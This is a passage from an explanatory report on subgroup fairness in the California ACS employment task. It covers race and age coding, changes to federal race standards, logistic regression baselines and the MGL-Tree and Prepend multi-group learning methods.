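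Comparing leaves does much the same thing without a formula. Comparing Black women aged 35 to 59 with White women of the same ages removes most of the effect of age, though some remains because the bands are wide. The oldest band runs from people in their early sixties, many of whom still work, to people in their nineties. Two race groups could have equal numbers of people in that band but different numbers of retirement age.

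### Coarser divisions

A study needs a simpler division if it has less data or its method can handle only a few groups. Each simplification leaves some groups of people unexamined.

Ding and colleagues compare White and Black people when they measure demographic parity. In California, those two groups have 250,063 records, so the comparison leaves out a third of the file. Keeping the four largest race groups would leave out only 5.7 percent of the file, but this includes every Native person and everyone of two or more races. A classifier trained on the full file would still make predictions about them, but nobody would see how often those predictions were wrong.

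Merging rare groups keeps everyone in the results but can be almost as uninformative as leaving those groups out. Combining Native people, people of some other race and people of two or more races gives a group of 67,825, of whom 5 percent are Native and 68 percent are of "some other race". If the error rate rose by ten percentage points for Native people alone, the merged group's error rate would rise by only half a point.

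Dividing by sex alone gives two groups of nearly equal size, each with more than 37,000 test records, so random noise is a minor concern. But gaps can still cancel, as in the earlier examples, because comparing men with women cannot detect a classifier that performs poorly on men of one race and women of another.

Splitting age at the mean also gives two large groups, but it suits this task badly. Employment is low among the young, high in middle age and low again among the old. A cut around 40 puts workers in their late thirties with schoolchildren and workers in their forties with pensioners, so each group mixes people who mostly work with people who mostly do not. The mean also depends on which records are included. If the mean age is 39 and a fifth of the records are children with an average age of 8, removing the children raises the mean to (39 − 0.2 × 8)/0.8, or nearly 47. Two studies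 that split at the mean could therefore place a 43-year-old in different groups. Fixed boundaries, such as 35 and 60, keep the groups consistent across studies.

### What the codes leave out

The ACS asks about race and Hispanic origin separately, so none of the nine race codes means Hispanic, and a Hispanic person can have any of them. The 1977 federal directive on race and ethnicity also separated the two, defining four racial categories and the ethnic categories "Hispanic origin" and "Not of Hispanic origin" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The employment task includes the race code but has no feature for Hispanic origin.

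This is a serious omission in California, where well over a third of residents are Hispanic. Some of them are in the "some other race" group, a box that Hispanic respondents regularly tick in federal surveys, according to TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026). But the group has only 12.3 percent of California's records, so most Hispanic Californians must have other codes. The group is also a poor stand-in for Hispanic origin in Florida, where it has just 2.2 percent of the records despite the state's large Hispanic population. Membership depends on how people answer a race question that does not offer the category they may have in mind.

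The White group therefore includes both Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people. If a third of the group were Hispanic, and the error rate were 24 percent for them and 18 percent for the rest, a study would report 20 percent for the whole group and would not show the six-point gap within it.

Researchers can add Hispanic origin as a yes-or-no attribute, because the public file contains answers to every survey question and folktables lets users define their own tasks. This would double the number of leaves from 36 to 72. Because the division would no longer be the standard one, its leaf errors could not be compared directly with those in earlier papers.

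People of Middle Eastern or North African origin also have no code. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) estimates that there were between 3.1 and 5.2 million of them in 2024, depending on how ancestry, race and language are counted. Code 9 groups all combinations of races together, so someone who reports being both Black and White is in that group and does not affect the error measured for Black people.

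Sex has two codes, male and female, and the survey does not collect gender identity, so researchers cannot use the task to test how a classifier treats non-binary people or whether it treats transgender people differently from others. According to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the Justice Department has asked for ACS questions on gender identity and sexual orientation under Democratic administrations, and the first Trump administration blocked an earlier attempt to add one on sexual orientation.

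### Changes to the race codes

The same race code can cover different people in different years. The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9 percent) in the 2010 census to 33.8 million (10.2 percent) in 2020. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change.

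Those figures come from the census held every ten years, but the Census Bureau also runs the ACS, and ACS files from 2020 onwards are likely to reflect similar changes. At its release, folktables covered 2014 to 2018, before those changes. In Deng and Hsu's data, people of two or more races are 4.8 percent of Californians. If the same division were applied to a recent file, this group could be much larger and include people whose earlier answers would have put them under a single race.

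Such a shift can change a fairness result even if the classifier's predictions stay the same. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 20 percent on 1,000 White people and 15 percent on 100 people of two or more races. A new coding rule then moves 80 people, with an error rate of 25 percent, from the first group to the second. The error rates become 180/920, or 19.6 percent, and 35/180, or 19.4 percent, so the five-point gap nearly disappears.

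A bigger change has not yet reached the survey. In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2024) replaced the 1997 federal standard for data on race and ethnicity. The new standard requires one combined question on race and ethnicity, a separate Middle Eastern or North African category and more detailed answers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024). "Hispanic or Latino" would become an answer alongside "White" and "Black".

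In December 2025, The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Puerto Rico Community Survey and ACS Revisions* (2025) reported that the bureau planned to introduce the combined question in the 2027 ACS. By then, OMB (2025) had confirmed in September that the standard remained in effect but had postponed two deadlines, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) had reported that Trump officials were considering not using the revisions. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans for adopting the standard.

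The bureau then reversed course, stating in a filing dated May 11, 2026, that the ACS would use the 1997 standards, as TPM reported. The filing cites OMB's extension as the reason, according to a reply to Anderson that quotes it in *The latest FRN on the ACS and PRCS*, a thread on a forum for users of federal data. Agencies still have to comply with the 2024 standard by September 28, 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*.

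In September 2026 the bureau also proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. Contreras notes that the proposal would still allow the questions in the ACS, so it does not by itself threaten the task's race feature.

Researchers can expect the ACS to keep separate questions on race and Hispanic origin through the 2027 survey. If a later survey combines them, someone who now ticks "some other race" and, separately, "Hispanic" could tick only "Hispanic or Latino". The "some other race" group would probably shrink sharply in California, and a model's error rates for the group before and after the change would be measured on different populations.

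## Why is logistic regression the usual baseline?

A baseline is the ordinary classifier against which researchers measure a new method. On the California employment task it is often a logistic regression fitted to everyone in the training set at once. Fitting one is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Let f be a model, xᵢ the features of person i, yᵢ that person's label and ℓ a function that measures how bad a prediction is. The average loss, or empirical risk, is

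L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and ERM picks the f with the smallest L(f) from some class of models.

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum z into a probability p:

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an invented model has an intercept of −1, a weight of 0.02 per year of age and a weight of 0.9 for a bachelor's degree. For the 34-year-old graduate from the first section, z is −1 + (0.02 × 34) + 0.9 = 0.58, which gives a 64 percent probability of being employed. The model labels people as employed when p is above 50 percent, so it predicts that she has a job.

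The usual loss for this model is the logistic loss,

ℓ = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

If the graduate has a job, her loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.45. If she doesn't, it is −ln 0.36, or 1.02. The loss is much larger for confident mistakes, so a prediction of 99 percent for someone without a job gives a loss of 4.6.

Researchers mostly care about the share of wrong predictions, but that share is awkward to minimise directly. A small change in a weight usually changes no predictions, so the error rate stays the same and can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weight. The logistic loss, however, changes smoothly with every weight. Deng and Hsu call it a typical surrogate for the error. They minimise it in training, then count wrong predictions on the test set.

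The derivative of the loss with respect to z is simple. Because dp/dz = p(1 − p), the derivative of −ln p is p − 1 and the derivative of −ln(1 − p) is p. Both cases fit the formula p − y. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the weight of feature j is therefore

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ.

The software starts with every weight at zero, which gives everyone a probability of 50 percent. It then computes these derivatives, moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, and repeats until the derivatives are close to zero.

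### Is the baseline easy to reproduce?

The best argument for logistic regression is that every minimum of its loss is a global minimum. The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is always positive, and z is a weighted sum of the features. The average loss is thus convex, or bowl-shaped, and any point where its derivatives are zero is a global minimum. Two research groups using the same records and features should therefore get the same predictions. A random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the data, gives slightly different predictions with each random seed, and a neural network can end up with different weights each time it is trained.

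In practice, a finite optimum may not exist. If the model has a separate weight for residents of institutions, who always have the label 0, the loss keeps falling as that weight goes towards minus infinity. By default, scikit-learn, the Python library that both Ding and colleagues and Deng and Hsu use, adds a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights to the total loss, which keeps the weights finite and makes the optimum unique. The library also stops after 100 steps by default. That can be too early when age runs to 99 and most other features have only a few values, so putting the features on a common scale can change the result.

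The bigger problem is that "logistic regression on the employment task" can refer to more than one model. Researchers choose whether to include children, whether to use race and sex as features, and how to turn categories into numbers, and each choice changes the optimum.

### How common is it?

Recent papers on census data often use logistic regression, but rarely on its own. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* compares its method with logistic regression, random forests, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (a version of gradient-boosted trees) and two pretrained neural networks. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) fits a logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest to California data on income and health coverage, and presents the decision tree in the main text. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and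 Ligett, 2026) uses only logistic regression in its experiment on California incomes. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) fits a logistic model to a version of the employment task.

Other papers use stronger models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses XGBoost to predict employment in California's 2014 data, citing its accuracy on tabular data. It uses logistic regression only as an "inspector" that looks for unequal treatment between pairs of racial groups, because the weights are easy to interpret. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) starts from a neural network, which is 85.6 percent accurate on UCI Adult. Logistic regression reaches about 85 percent on the same dataset, so it would have been almost as strong a baseline.

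Ding and colleagues started their fairness experiments with gradient-boosted trees, which trained quickly and were consistently more accurate than logistic regression and random forests. They add that other starting models gave qualitatively similar results. These papers are too few to show which model is the most common baseline in the field, but they do show that boosted trees are a serious candidate.

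### Wrapping a fairness method around it

Many fairness methods change a classifier's inputs or outputs without changing its design. Logistic regression suits them because it trains fast, accepts a different weight for each training example and outputs probabilities.

Exponentiated Gradient, a method that enforces fairness during training, needs a classifier that trains quickly and accepts example weights. It refits the classifier many times, each time giving more weight to examples that would help close a gap between groups. Benger and Ligett's method needs a classifier that outputs probabilities. It first adjusts these so that, among men and women separately, about 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 have high incomes. An algorithm then turns the scores into decisions so that a positive prediction is as likely to be correct for men as for women, and so is a negative prediction.

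These fairness methods don't require logistic regression. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* applies Exponentiated Gradient to random forests and XGBoost as well, and threshold adjustment works with any model that outputs a score. Logistic regression is convenient because these methods can be wrapped around it, but that is no reason to leave out other models.

### Ignoring groups

The choice of ERM is better justified, because a method that trains for subgroups needs to be compared with one that does not. ERM minimizes the average loss, which, like the overall error, counts each group in proportion to its size. Deng and Hsu's California data have about 65 times as many White people as Native people, so cutting the average loss of Native people by 0.1 lowers the total as much as cutting the average loss of White people by 0.0015. ERM will therefore make the fit much worse for Native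 people if that makes it even slightly better for White people.

An ERM classifier ignores groups in its loss, but the standard task includes race and sex as features, so the classifier can give different predictions to two people who differ only in race. If a researcher removes these features, the baseline ignores groups in both the loss and the features. Papers should specify which baseline they use.

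The argument also applies to other models. Boosted trees that minimise the average logistic loss are an equally good example of training without regard to groups. Logistic regression is the natural baseline only when the new method also builds on it.

### What the fit guarantees for each group

Although ERM ignores groups, logistic regression gives some groups a guarantee. At the minimum of the unpenalised loss, every derivative is zero, so for each feature j

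Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0.

This is called the first-order condition. Suppose feature j is an indicator for group g, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Non-members then drop out of the sum, which leaves

Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ, with both sums over the members of g.

Dividing both sides by n_g, the number of people in the group, shows that the average predicted probability in the group equals the share of the group that is employed. The intercept acts as a feature equal to 1 for everyone, so the averages also match over the whole training set. If the model has an indicator for every race except one, the averages match for the remaining race too, because its totals are the overall totals minus those of the other races.

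Bharti and colleagues study this property under the name multiaccuracy, which allows small gaps. They achieve it by using least squares to choose a constant to add to an existing model's predictions for each group. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the same equation, in which pᵢ − yᵢ sums to zero in each group. A logistic regression with group indicators thus achieves multiaccuracy on its training data without a separate correction. Multicalibration is stricter because it requires predictions to match outcomes at every level of the prediction.

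The tolerance matters for small groups because Bharti and colleagues multiply a group's average gap by the group's share of the population. If predictions for Native Californians were ten percentage points too high on average, the measured violation would be only 0.09 percentage points.

Scikit-learn's default penalty barely affects the guarantee. With it, the sum of pᵢ − yᵢ in a group equals minus the weight on that group's indicator, so the average gap is the size of the weight divided by n_g. If a training set has about 2,800 Native people and the weight on their indicator is −0.5, the gap is 0.02 percentage points. With the same weight, a group with 324 training records, about the size of the smallest leaf group in the previous section, has a gap of 0.15 points.

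But a model can match a group's average and still make many errors within the group. Suppose 60 percent of a group is employed and the model gives each member a 60 percent probability of being employed. The averages match, but the classifier labels everyone in the group as employed and is wrong about 40 percent of them. The match is also guaranteed only on the training records, though in a large group the test averages should be close.

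Nor does the guarantee extend to intersections. Suppose a training set has 100 people in each combination of two races and two sexes, with these invented employment rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Black | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Both races | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The model has an intercept, an indicator for Black people and an indicator for women. If it gives everyone a probability of 70 percent, its average prediction matches the actual employment rate for both races and both sexes. All the derivatives are then zero, so this is the optimum. But the predictions are ten points too low for White men and Black women, and ten points too high for White women and Black men.

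Adding one indicator, for Black women, lets the model match the employment rates of all four groups, because it then has four adjustable numbers for four rates. Dividing people into six races, two sexes and three age bands produces 36 leaves. An intercept and separate indicators for each attribute provide only 1 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 9 adjustable numbers, so a researcher would have to add 27 columns for combinations of attributes to match all 36 leaf averages.

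### Race as a number from 1 to 9

The guarantee for racial groups also fails if race enters the model as a single number. The survey's race codes are only labels, but a logistic regression multiplies them by a weight. The difference in z due to race between White people (code 1) and people of some other race (code 8) must then be seven times the difference between White people and Black people (code 2).

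The first-order condition for this feature requires only that the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ) × codeᵢ is zero. Overestimates for one race can cancel underestimates for another. In the next example, each race has 100 people and race is the only feature:

| Race | Code | Employed | Predicted, race as one number | Predicted, race as indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 68% | 60% | 68% |
| Black | 2 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
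| Asian | 6 | 62% | 60% | 62% |

When race is coded as a single number, the gaps between prediction and outcome are −8, 10 and −2 points. These gaps sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by the race codes: −8 × 1 + 10 × 2 − 2 × 6 = 0. The optimal weight on race is therefore zero, although the employment rates of White and Black people differ by 18 points. Someone who looked only at the weight would wrongly conclude that race and employment were unrelated.

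Standardising the codes (rescaling them to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one) does not help, because it preserves their order and relative spacing. Sex causes no trouble because it has only two codes. A feature that is 1 for men and 2 for women equals an indicator for women plus one, and the intercept absorbs the extra one.

The standard remedy is one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with an indicator for each category. If the researcher does this for everything except age, the employment task's sixteen features become almost a hundred columns. Practice varies:

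- Ding and colleagues used one-hot encoding in their experiments on Adult. For the baseline accuracies on the new tasks they mention standardising the features but not one-hot encoding, so those models probably used the raw codes.
- *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), which predicts incomes in California, enters the codes for occupation, marital status and other categories directly as numbers. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation.
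- *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* uses indicators for the categories, including a separate one for missing values. It leaves race and sex out of the features, so nothing in the fit makes the average prediction match for each race.
- *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) one-hot encodes race, marital status and six other features of the employment task, then compresses the data into 20 principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original columns. A logistic regression on these components would guarantee matching averages for a race only if some combination of the 20 reproduced that race's indicator.

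Encoding also determines how much the model can use codes that reveal the label. Residents of institutions have code 16 for their relationship to the household, between "other nonrelative" at 15 and residents of dormitories and similar places at 17. Logistic regression cannot single out code 16 with one weight on the raw code, but it can if that code has its own indicator. A decision tree can isolate it from the raw codes by splitting once below 16 and once above it. Part of the advantage of trees over logistic regression on raw codes may therefore come from isolating codes that reveal the label because of census definitions.

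### Why a straight line in age fits poorly

Employment rises and then falls with age, but a logistic regression with age as a single column can only steadily raise or steadily lower the predicted log-odds of employment as age increases, with the other features held constant.

Suppose there are 100 people at each of three ages, 20, 45 and 70, and 40, 80 and 40 percent of them are employed. The rising and falling halves cancel out, so the best weight on age is zero and everyone gets a probability of 53 percent. The classifier labels all 300 people as employed and makes 60 + 20 + 60 = 140 mistakes, an error of 47 percent. Adding the square of age as another feature allows a curve:

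z = 1.39 − 0.00287 × (age − 45)².

This gives probabilities of 40, 80 and 40 percent. The classifier now labels only the 45-year-olds as employed, and its error falls to 33 percent.

Deng and Hsu's counts for California suggest that the effect could be large in real data. Based on the previous section's rough shares of each age band that worked during the year, a rule with one cut-off that labels everyone aged 35 or over as employed would mislabel about 40 percent of people. A rule that labels everyone under 60 as employed would do no better. A rule with two cut-offs that labels only the middle band as employed would mislabel about 32 percent.

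The full model does better than these rules because other features also indicate age. Widowed people are mostly old, and people with a code for their parents' employment are mostly children. Removing children also makes the curve of employment by age easier to fit, because it removes much of the rising side. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* keeps only people aged 17 to 89, but it enters age as one standardised column, so its model still cannot fit the rise and fall of employment through age alone.

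The baseline's poor fit to age affects any comparison of age groups. With a separate logistic regression for each of three age bands, the predicted probability of employment can rise with age among the young and fall among the old. The separate models may therefore beat the baseline for both groups only because three short lines follow a curve better than one long line. The baseline might improve as much if it included the square of age or indicators for the age bands.

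### Is the baseline too weak?

Ding and colleagues measured the accuracy of logistic regression and boosted trees on national data from 2018, using default settings. The last column below shows logistic regression's improvement in accuracy over the constant prediction as a share of the boosted trees' improvement.

| Task | Constant prediction | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Share of the trees' lead |
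|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSEmployment | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 81% |
| ACSIncome | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 84% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% | 65% |
| ACSTravelTime | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% | 13% |
| ACSMobility | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% | 5% |

Logistic regression captures most of what the trees can predict about employment, but on mobility it hardly improves on giving everyone the same answer. On employment, the trees reduce its error by about a sixth, from 25.7 to 21.5 percent. These figures may not carry over exactly to California, because Ding and colleagues used at most 100,000 records per state, which left California with a smaller share of the data than of the population, and because the figures probably describe adults only.

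The 4.2-point gap between logistic regression and boosted trees can make a new method look better than it is. If a method reached 77 percent, a paper could report a 2.7-point improvement over logistic regression, even though boosted trees with default settings would beat the method by 1.5 points.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether fairness appears to reduce accuracy. The paper describes a neural network trained to make fair predictions on new tables of data. Averaged over 120 census tasks, one version is more accurate than logistic regression and does better on every fairness measure. But the fair versions are 2 to 11 percent less accurate than the strongest ordinary network of the same general kind.

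Defenders of a simple baseline can reply that a fairness experiment is meant to isolate the effect of an intervention, not to beat the most accurate classifier. Benger and Ligett, for example, changed only how a logistic regression's scores became decisions, and accuracy fell from 81.90 to 81.67 percent. Because the underlying model was the same, the 0.23-point loss measures their method's effect on that model's accuracy. A comparison with boosted trees would have mixed this effect with the difference between two kinds of model.

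The matched model does not have to be simple, though the reply is right that a matched comparison is needed. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* also compares its network with one that has the same basic design, training data and training budget but no fairness components, which isolates the effect of the intervention just as well. Ding and colleagues made a matched comparison with boosted trees too, measuring each classifier before and after an intervention.

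A simple baseline can even make it harder to isolate the effect of an intervention. Letting a logistic regression use different weights for different groups also makes it more flexible. Some of the gain may come from correcting the model's assumption that age has a linear effect, or from separating categories that had shared a single weight. Deng and Hsu found that their subgroup method improved simple models more than complex ones, with the smallest gains for random forests and XGBoost, as one would expect if flexibility accounts for part of the improvement. Flexibility may not account for all of it, because on California employment, logistic regression with their method also beat an ordinary random forest in almost every group.

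## How much does training for subgroup accuracy improve on the baseline?

On California employment, training for subgroups clearly helps logistic regression but helps tree ensembles much less. The main evidence is Deng and Hsu's *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, which compares one model fitted to everyone with methods that can give each group its own model. With logistic regression, their method was consistently at least as accurate as the single model across the 54 groups, and far more accurate in some. It is less clear how much of this gain is related to race or sex, because splitting people by age also corrects the single model's poor fit to age.

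### What multi-group learning requires

Multi-group learning means training one predictor that does nearly as well on every listed group as the best model of a given class does on that group. Let G be the list of groups, H the class of models (for example, all logistic regressions on the task's features) and L(f | g) the error of predictor f among members of group g in the whole population. A method achieves multi-group learning if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training data,

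L(f | g) − min L(h | g) ≤ ε(g) for every group g in G,

where the minimum is over all models h in H. The allowance ε(g) shrinks as the group's number of training records grows.

Suppose the best logistic regression for Black women has an error of 18 percent, the best one for White men has an error of 12 percent, and the allowance is two points for both groups. The predictor may then be wrong about at most 20 percent of Black women and 14 percent of White men. The definition doesn't require equal errors, so a group whose employment is hard to predict can still have a high error.

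The predictor f does not have to belong to H. Two groups may need different weights on the same feature, and then no single logistic regression can be best for both. All the methods below handle this by combining several models and using a person's group to choose which one makes the prediction.

### Group ERM, Prepend and MGL-Tree

Group ERM fits a model only to the members of one group. Deng and Hsu's experiment uses it as a separate benchmark for each group. For example, the result for Black people comes from a logistic regression fitted to all Black people, and the result for Black women comes from another fitted only to Black women. To get a single predictor, a researcher can fit one model per leaf group and use it to predict for the people in that leaf.

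Separate leaf models have the weakness that each is trained on little data. If a race group consists of six equal leaves, each model learns from a sixth of the group's records. The theoretical error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so the bound for the race group is √6 (about 2.4) times as large as for one model fitted to the whole group.

Prepend, which Tosh and Hsu proposed in 2022, builds a list of rules such as "if the person is a Black woman, use model 7". It works as follows:

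1. Fit a model to everyone and make it the last entry in the list.
2. Search for the group and model that would reduce the group's training error the most, after subtracting a required margin.
3. If the reduction is at least as large as the margin, put that group and model at the front of the list. Otherwise stop.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the longer list.

Prepend predicts using the first rule in its list that applies to the person. The groups can overlap in any way.

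MGL-Tree, Deng and Hsu's own method, requires nested groups. It starts with a model fitted to everyone and then goes down the tree one level at a time, through the race groups, the groups by race and sex, and finally the leaves. At each group g it fits a model to the members of g and compares it with the model that g would otherwise inherit from its parent, the next larger group. It replaces the inherited model if

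(training error of the inherited model in g) − (training error of g's own model in g) ≥ ε(g).

If the improvement is smaller than the margin ε(g), the group keeps the inherited model. An invented example with a margin of two points shows how this works:

| Group | Error of inherited model | Error of own model | Improvement | Model the group ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 22% | 21% | 1 point | The model for everyone |
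| Black women | 23% | 19% | 4 points | Black women's own model |
| Black women aged 60 or over | 12% | 11% | 1 point | Black women's model |

A 62-year-old Black woman therefore gets a prediction from the model for Black women. The margin guards against overfitting, because a model fitted to a small group can lower the training error by chance.

A replacement never undoes earlier improvements, because it changes predictions only inside g, where it lowers the training error. The training error of every larger group that contains g therefore also falls, and groups that don't overlap with g are unaffected.

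For nested groups, MGL-Tree has a better theoretical guarantee than Prepend. Its bound for a group shrinks with the square root of the group's number of records, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. Prepend's bound shrinks with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as much. Prepend's bound also depends on the size of the smallest group in the list. In California that group is probably Native men aged 60 or over, who make up about 0.1 percent of the records, and their small share multiplies the bound by about ten for every group. These are worst-case bounds, and the two methods can still perform similarly on real data.

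### Which margin did the experiment use?

The margin in the theory is far too large for this task. For models such as logistic regression, Deng and Hsu's theorem sets it to

ε(g) = 18 × √(2d × ln(16 × |G| × n / δ) / n_g),

where n is the number of training records, n_g is the number from group g, |G| is the number of groups, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. A linear classifier with sixteen features has d = 17.

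The largest leaf is probably White women under 35, with around 51,000 records, or 41,000 in a training set with 80 percent of the data. With n = 300,828, 54 groups and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 22.4 and the margin is

18 × √(2 × 17 × 22.4 / 41,000) = 2.45.

An error rate can't fall by more than 1, so MGL-Tree could never replace the inherited model in this leaf. The margin is 1.15 even for the group of all White Californians, which has about 185,000 training records. With the theoretical margin, the method would return the ordinary logistic regression for everyone. A margin of five percentage points would require almost 100 million training records from a single group, about two and a half times California's population.

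Deng and Hsu don't report the margin they used in the experiments, but their results show that it was much smaller than the formula's. MGL-Tree gave Native women aged 35 to 59 their own model, although this leaf has only about 470 training records, for which the formula gives a margin of about 23. If the inherited model had an error of 20 percent there, the margin used was at most 0.2, less than a hundredth of the theoretical value. The theorem's guarantee for new data therefore doesn't cover the predictor in the experiment, and the evidence for the method on this task comes from its test results.

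### The California results

Deng and Hsu tested six model settings: logistic regression, decision trees with a maximum depth of 2, 4 or 8, random forests, and XGBoost. They trained each in four ways, with ordinary ERM, Group ERM, Prepend and MGL-Tree. They held out 20 percent of the records for testing and repeated the procedure ten times, drawing a new random split and retraining the models each time.

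For logistic regression, Deng and Hsu plot the test error of all four methods in each of the 54 groups. MGL-Tree's error is consistently about the same as or lower than the errors of ERM and Group ERM. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without listing the values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. Deng and Hsu point out the large gain over ERM for White men aged 60 or over. This group is one of the largest leaves, so the method's benefits are not limited to small minorities.

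They also list the model that each leaf used in a trained predictor. The table shows how many of each race group's six leaves used their own model.

| Race group | Employment, MGL-Tree | Employment, Prepend | Income, MGL-Tree | Income, Prepend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Black | 4 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Native | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Some other race | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
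| Two or more races | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 26 | 36 | 10 | 28 |

On employment, MGL-Tree used a leaf's own model in 26 of the 36 leaves. Eight of the others kept the model trained on everyone, and two used the model trained on men of two or more races. On income, only 10 leaves used their own model, while 16 kept the model trained on everyone and 10 used a model trained on their whole race group.

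In the 26 leaves with their own model, MGL-Tree uses the same model as Group ERM, so its lead must come from the other ten leaves and from the larger groups. For White people as a whole, for example, Group ERM uses one logistic regression, while MGL-Tree uses six.

For each of the 36 leaves, Prepend used the leaf's own model, which amounts to fitting 36 separate logistic regressions. Deng and Hsu report that on the employment task, Prepend performed about as well as MGL-Tree in the vast majority of groups, though MGL-Tree did better in several. A researcher could therefore get most of the gain on this task by fitting the 36 regressions directly, without either algorithm.

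On income, MGL-Tree did better than Prepend in many groups. Deng and Hsu attribute this to Prepend adding rules in an arbitrary order and overfitting the small leaves, while MGL-Tree tries the larger groups first. The margin may also have contributed. In the eight employment leaves where MGL-Tree kept the model for everyone, neither the leaf's own model nor the model of any larger group containing it had beaten the model for everyone by the margin. With the same margin and training records, Prepend should have kept the model for everyone in those leaves too. It didn't, so the two predictors probably came from different margins or different random splits, or the code differed from the published rules in some other way. Comparing the two methods over a range of margins would show whether the order of the groups matters by itself.

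### Group differences or a better fit to age?

Separate models could predict employment better for two reasons. First, the features may relate to employment differently in different groups. For example, marriage may go with a higher chance of employment among men and a lower one among women, and a logistic regression with one weight for marriage can't represent both. Second, dividing people into age bands may correct the baseline's poor fit to age, whatever their race or sex.

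The models MGL-Tree chose suggest that dividing people by age helped. A leaf can end up with the model for everyone only if its race group and its group by race and sex also kept that model. Black people, Native people, people of some other race and people of two or more races each have at least one such leaf, so a model for the race group failed to beat the model for everyone by the required margin in all four cases. Many of the leaves in those groups did get their own models once the tree divided people by age. The White and Asian leaves all have their own models, so their race groups may or may not have kept the model for everyone.

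The difference between the two tasks fits this explanation. The employment data include children and fully retired people, who are absent from the income data, so a single weight on age must account for much more variation. If training for subgroup accuracy corrects for this limitation, we would expect the large gain seen for White men aged 60 or over.

None of this rules out real differences between groups. Education or disability may matter more for employment at some ages than at others, and a model for each age band would pick this up too. The two explanations also overlap, since the age at which people stop working may differ by race or sex. Four logistic regressions would separate the effects:

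| Model | Can follow the rise and fall with age | Other weights differ by age band | Weights differ by race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a single weight on age | No | No | No |
| One model with a separate line in age for each band | Yes | No | No |
| One model per age band | Yes | Yes | No |
| One model per leaf | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The drop in test error from the first row to the second measures how much error comes from modeling age as a straight line. The drop from the second to the third shows whether other features relate to employment differently at different ages, and the drop from the third to the fourth shows what race and sex add. If nearly all the improvement came in the second row, adding a few columns to the baseline would help about as much as subgroup training. Deng and Hsu compare the first row with methods close to the last, so their results give the total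 improvement but not how much each step contributes.

Their alternative division, which replaces age with education, is only a partial check. Its lowest education level includes most of the children, so it still partly separates people by age.

### Why does the gain shrink with tree ensembles?

The improvement from MGL-Tree was largest for decision trees of depth 2, smaller for logistic regression and smallest for random forests and XGBoost. A tree of depth 2 applies at most two splits to each person, so it can't treat many groups differently. An ensemble of deeper trees can split on age, sex and race wherever this lowers the loss, and it can fit the rise and fall of employment with age, so separate group models have less to correct.

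Yet MGL-Tree with logistic regression had a lower error than an ordinary random forest in almost every group on California employment. A random forest can represent the same group differences and the same curve in age, so the forest's settings probably explain its higher error. Deng and Hsu changed only the criterion for choosing splits and left the other settings at scikit-learn's defaults, which let each tree keep splitting until the people at the end of each branch all have the same label or the same features.

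This makes each tree fit noise. Suppose that 70 percent of people with very similar features are employed. The best prediction for all of them is "employed", which is wrong 30 percent of the time. A tree that has split them into single individuals gives a new person the label of one training example. The two labels differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time. Averaging a hundred trees removes much of this noise, but the trees learn from overlapping samples and make some of the same mistakes. Logistic regression has far fewer parameters and is less prone to fitting noise, even when a leaf has only a few thousand records.

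The result therefore suggests that a default random forest is a weak baseline on this task. It doesn't show that linear group models beat tree ensembles in general. Requiring at least 50 training records at the end of each branch would be a simple test of this explanation.

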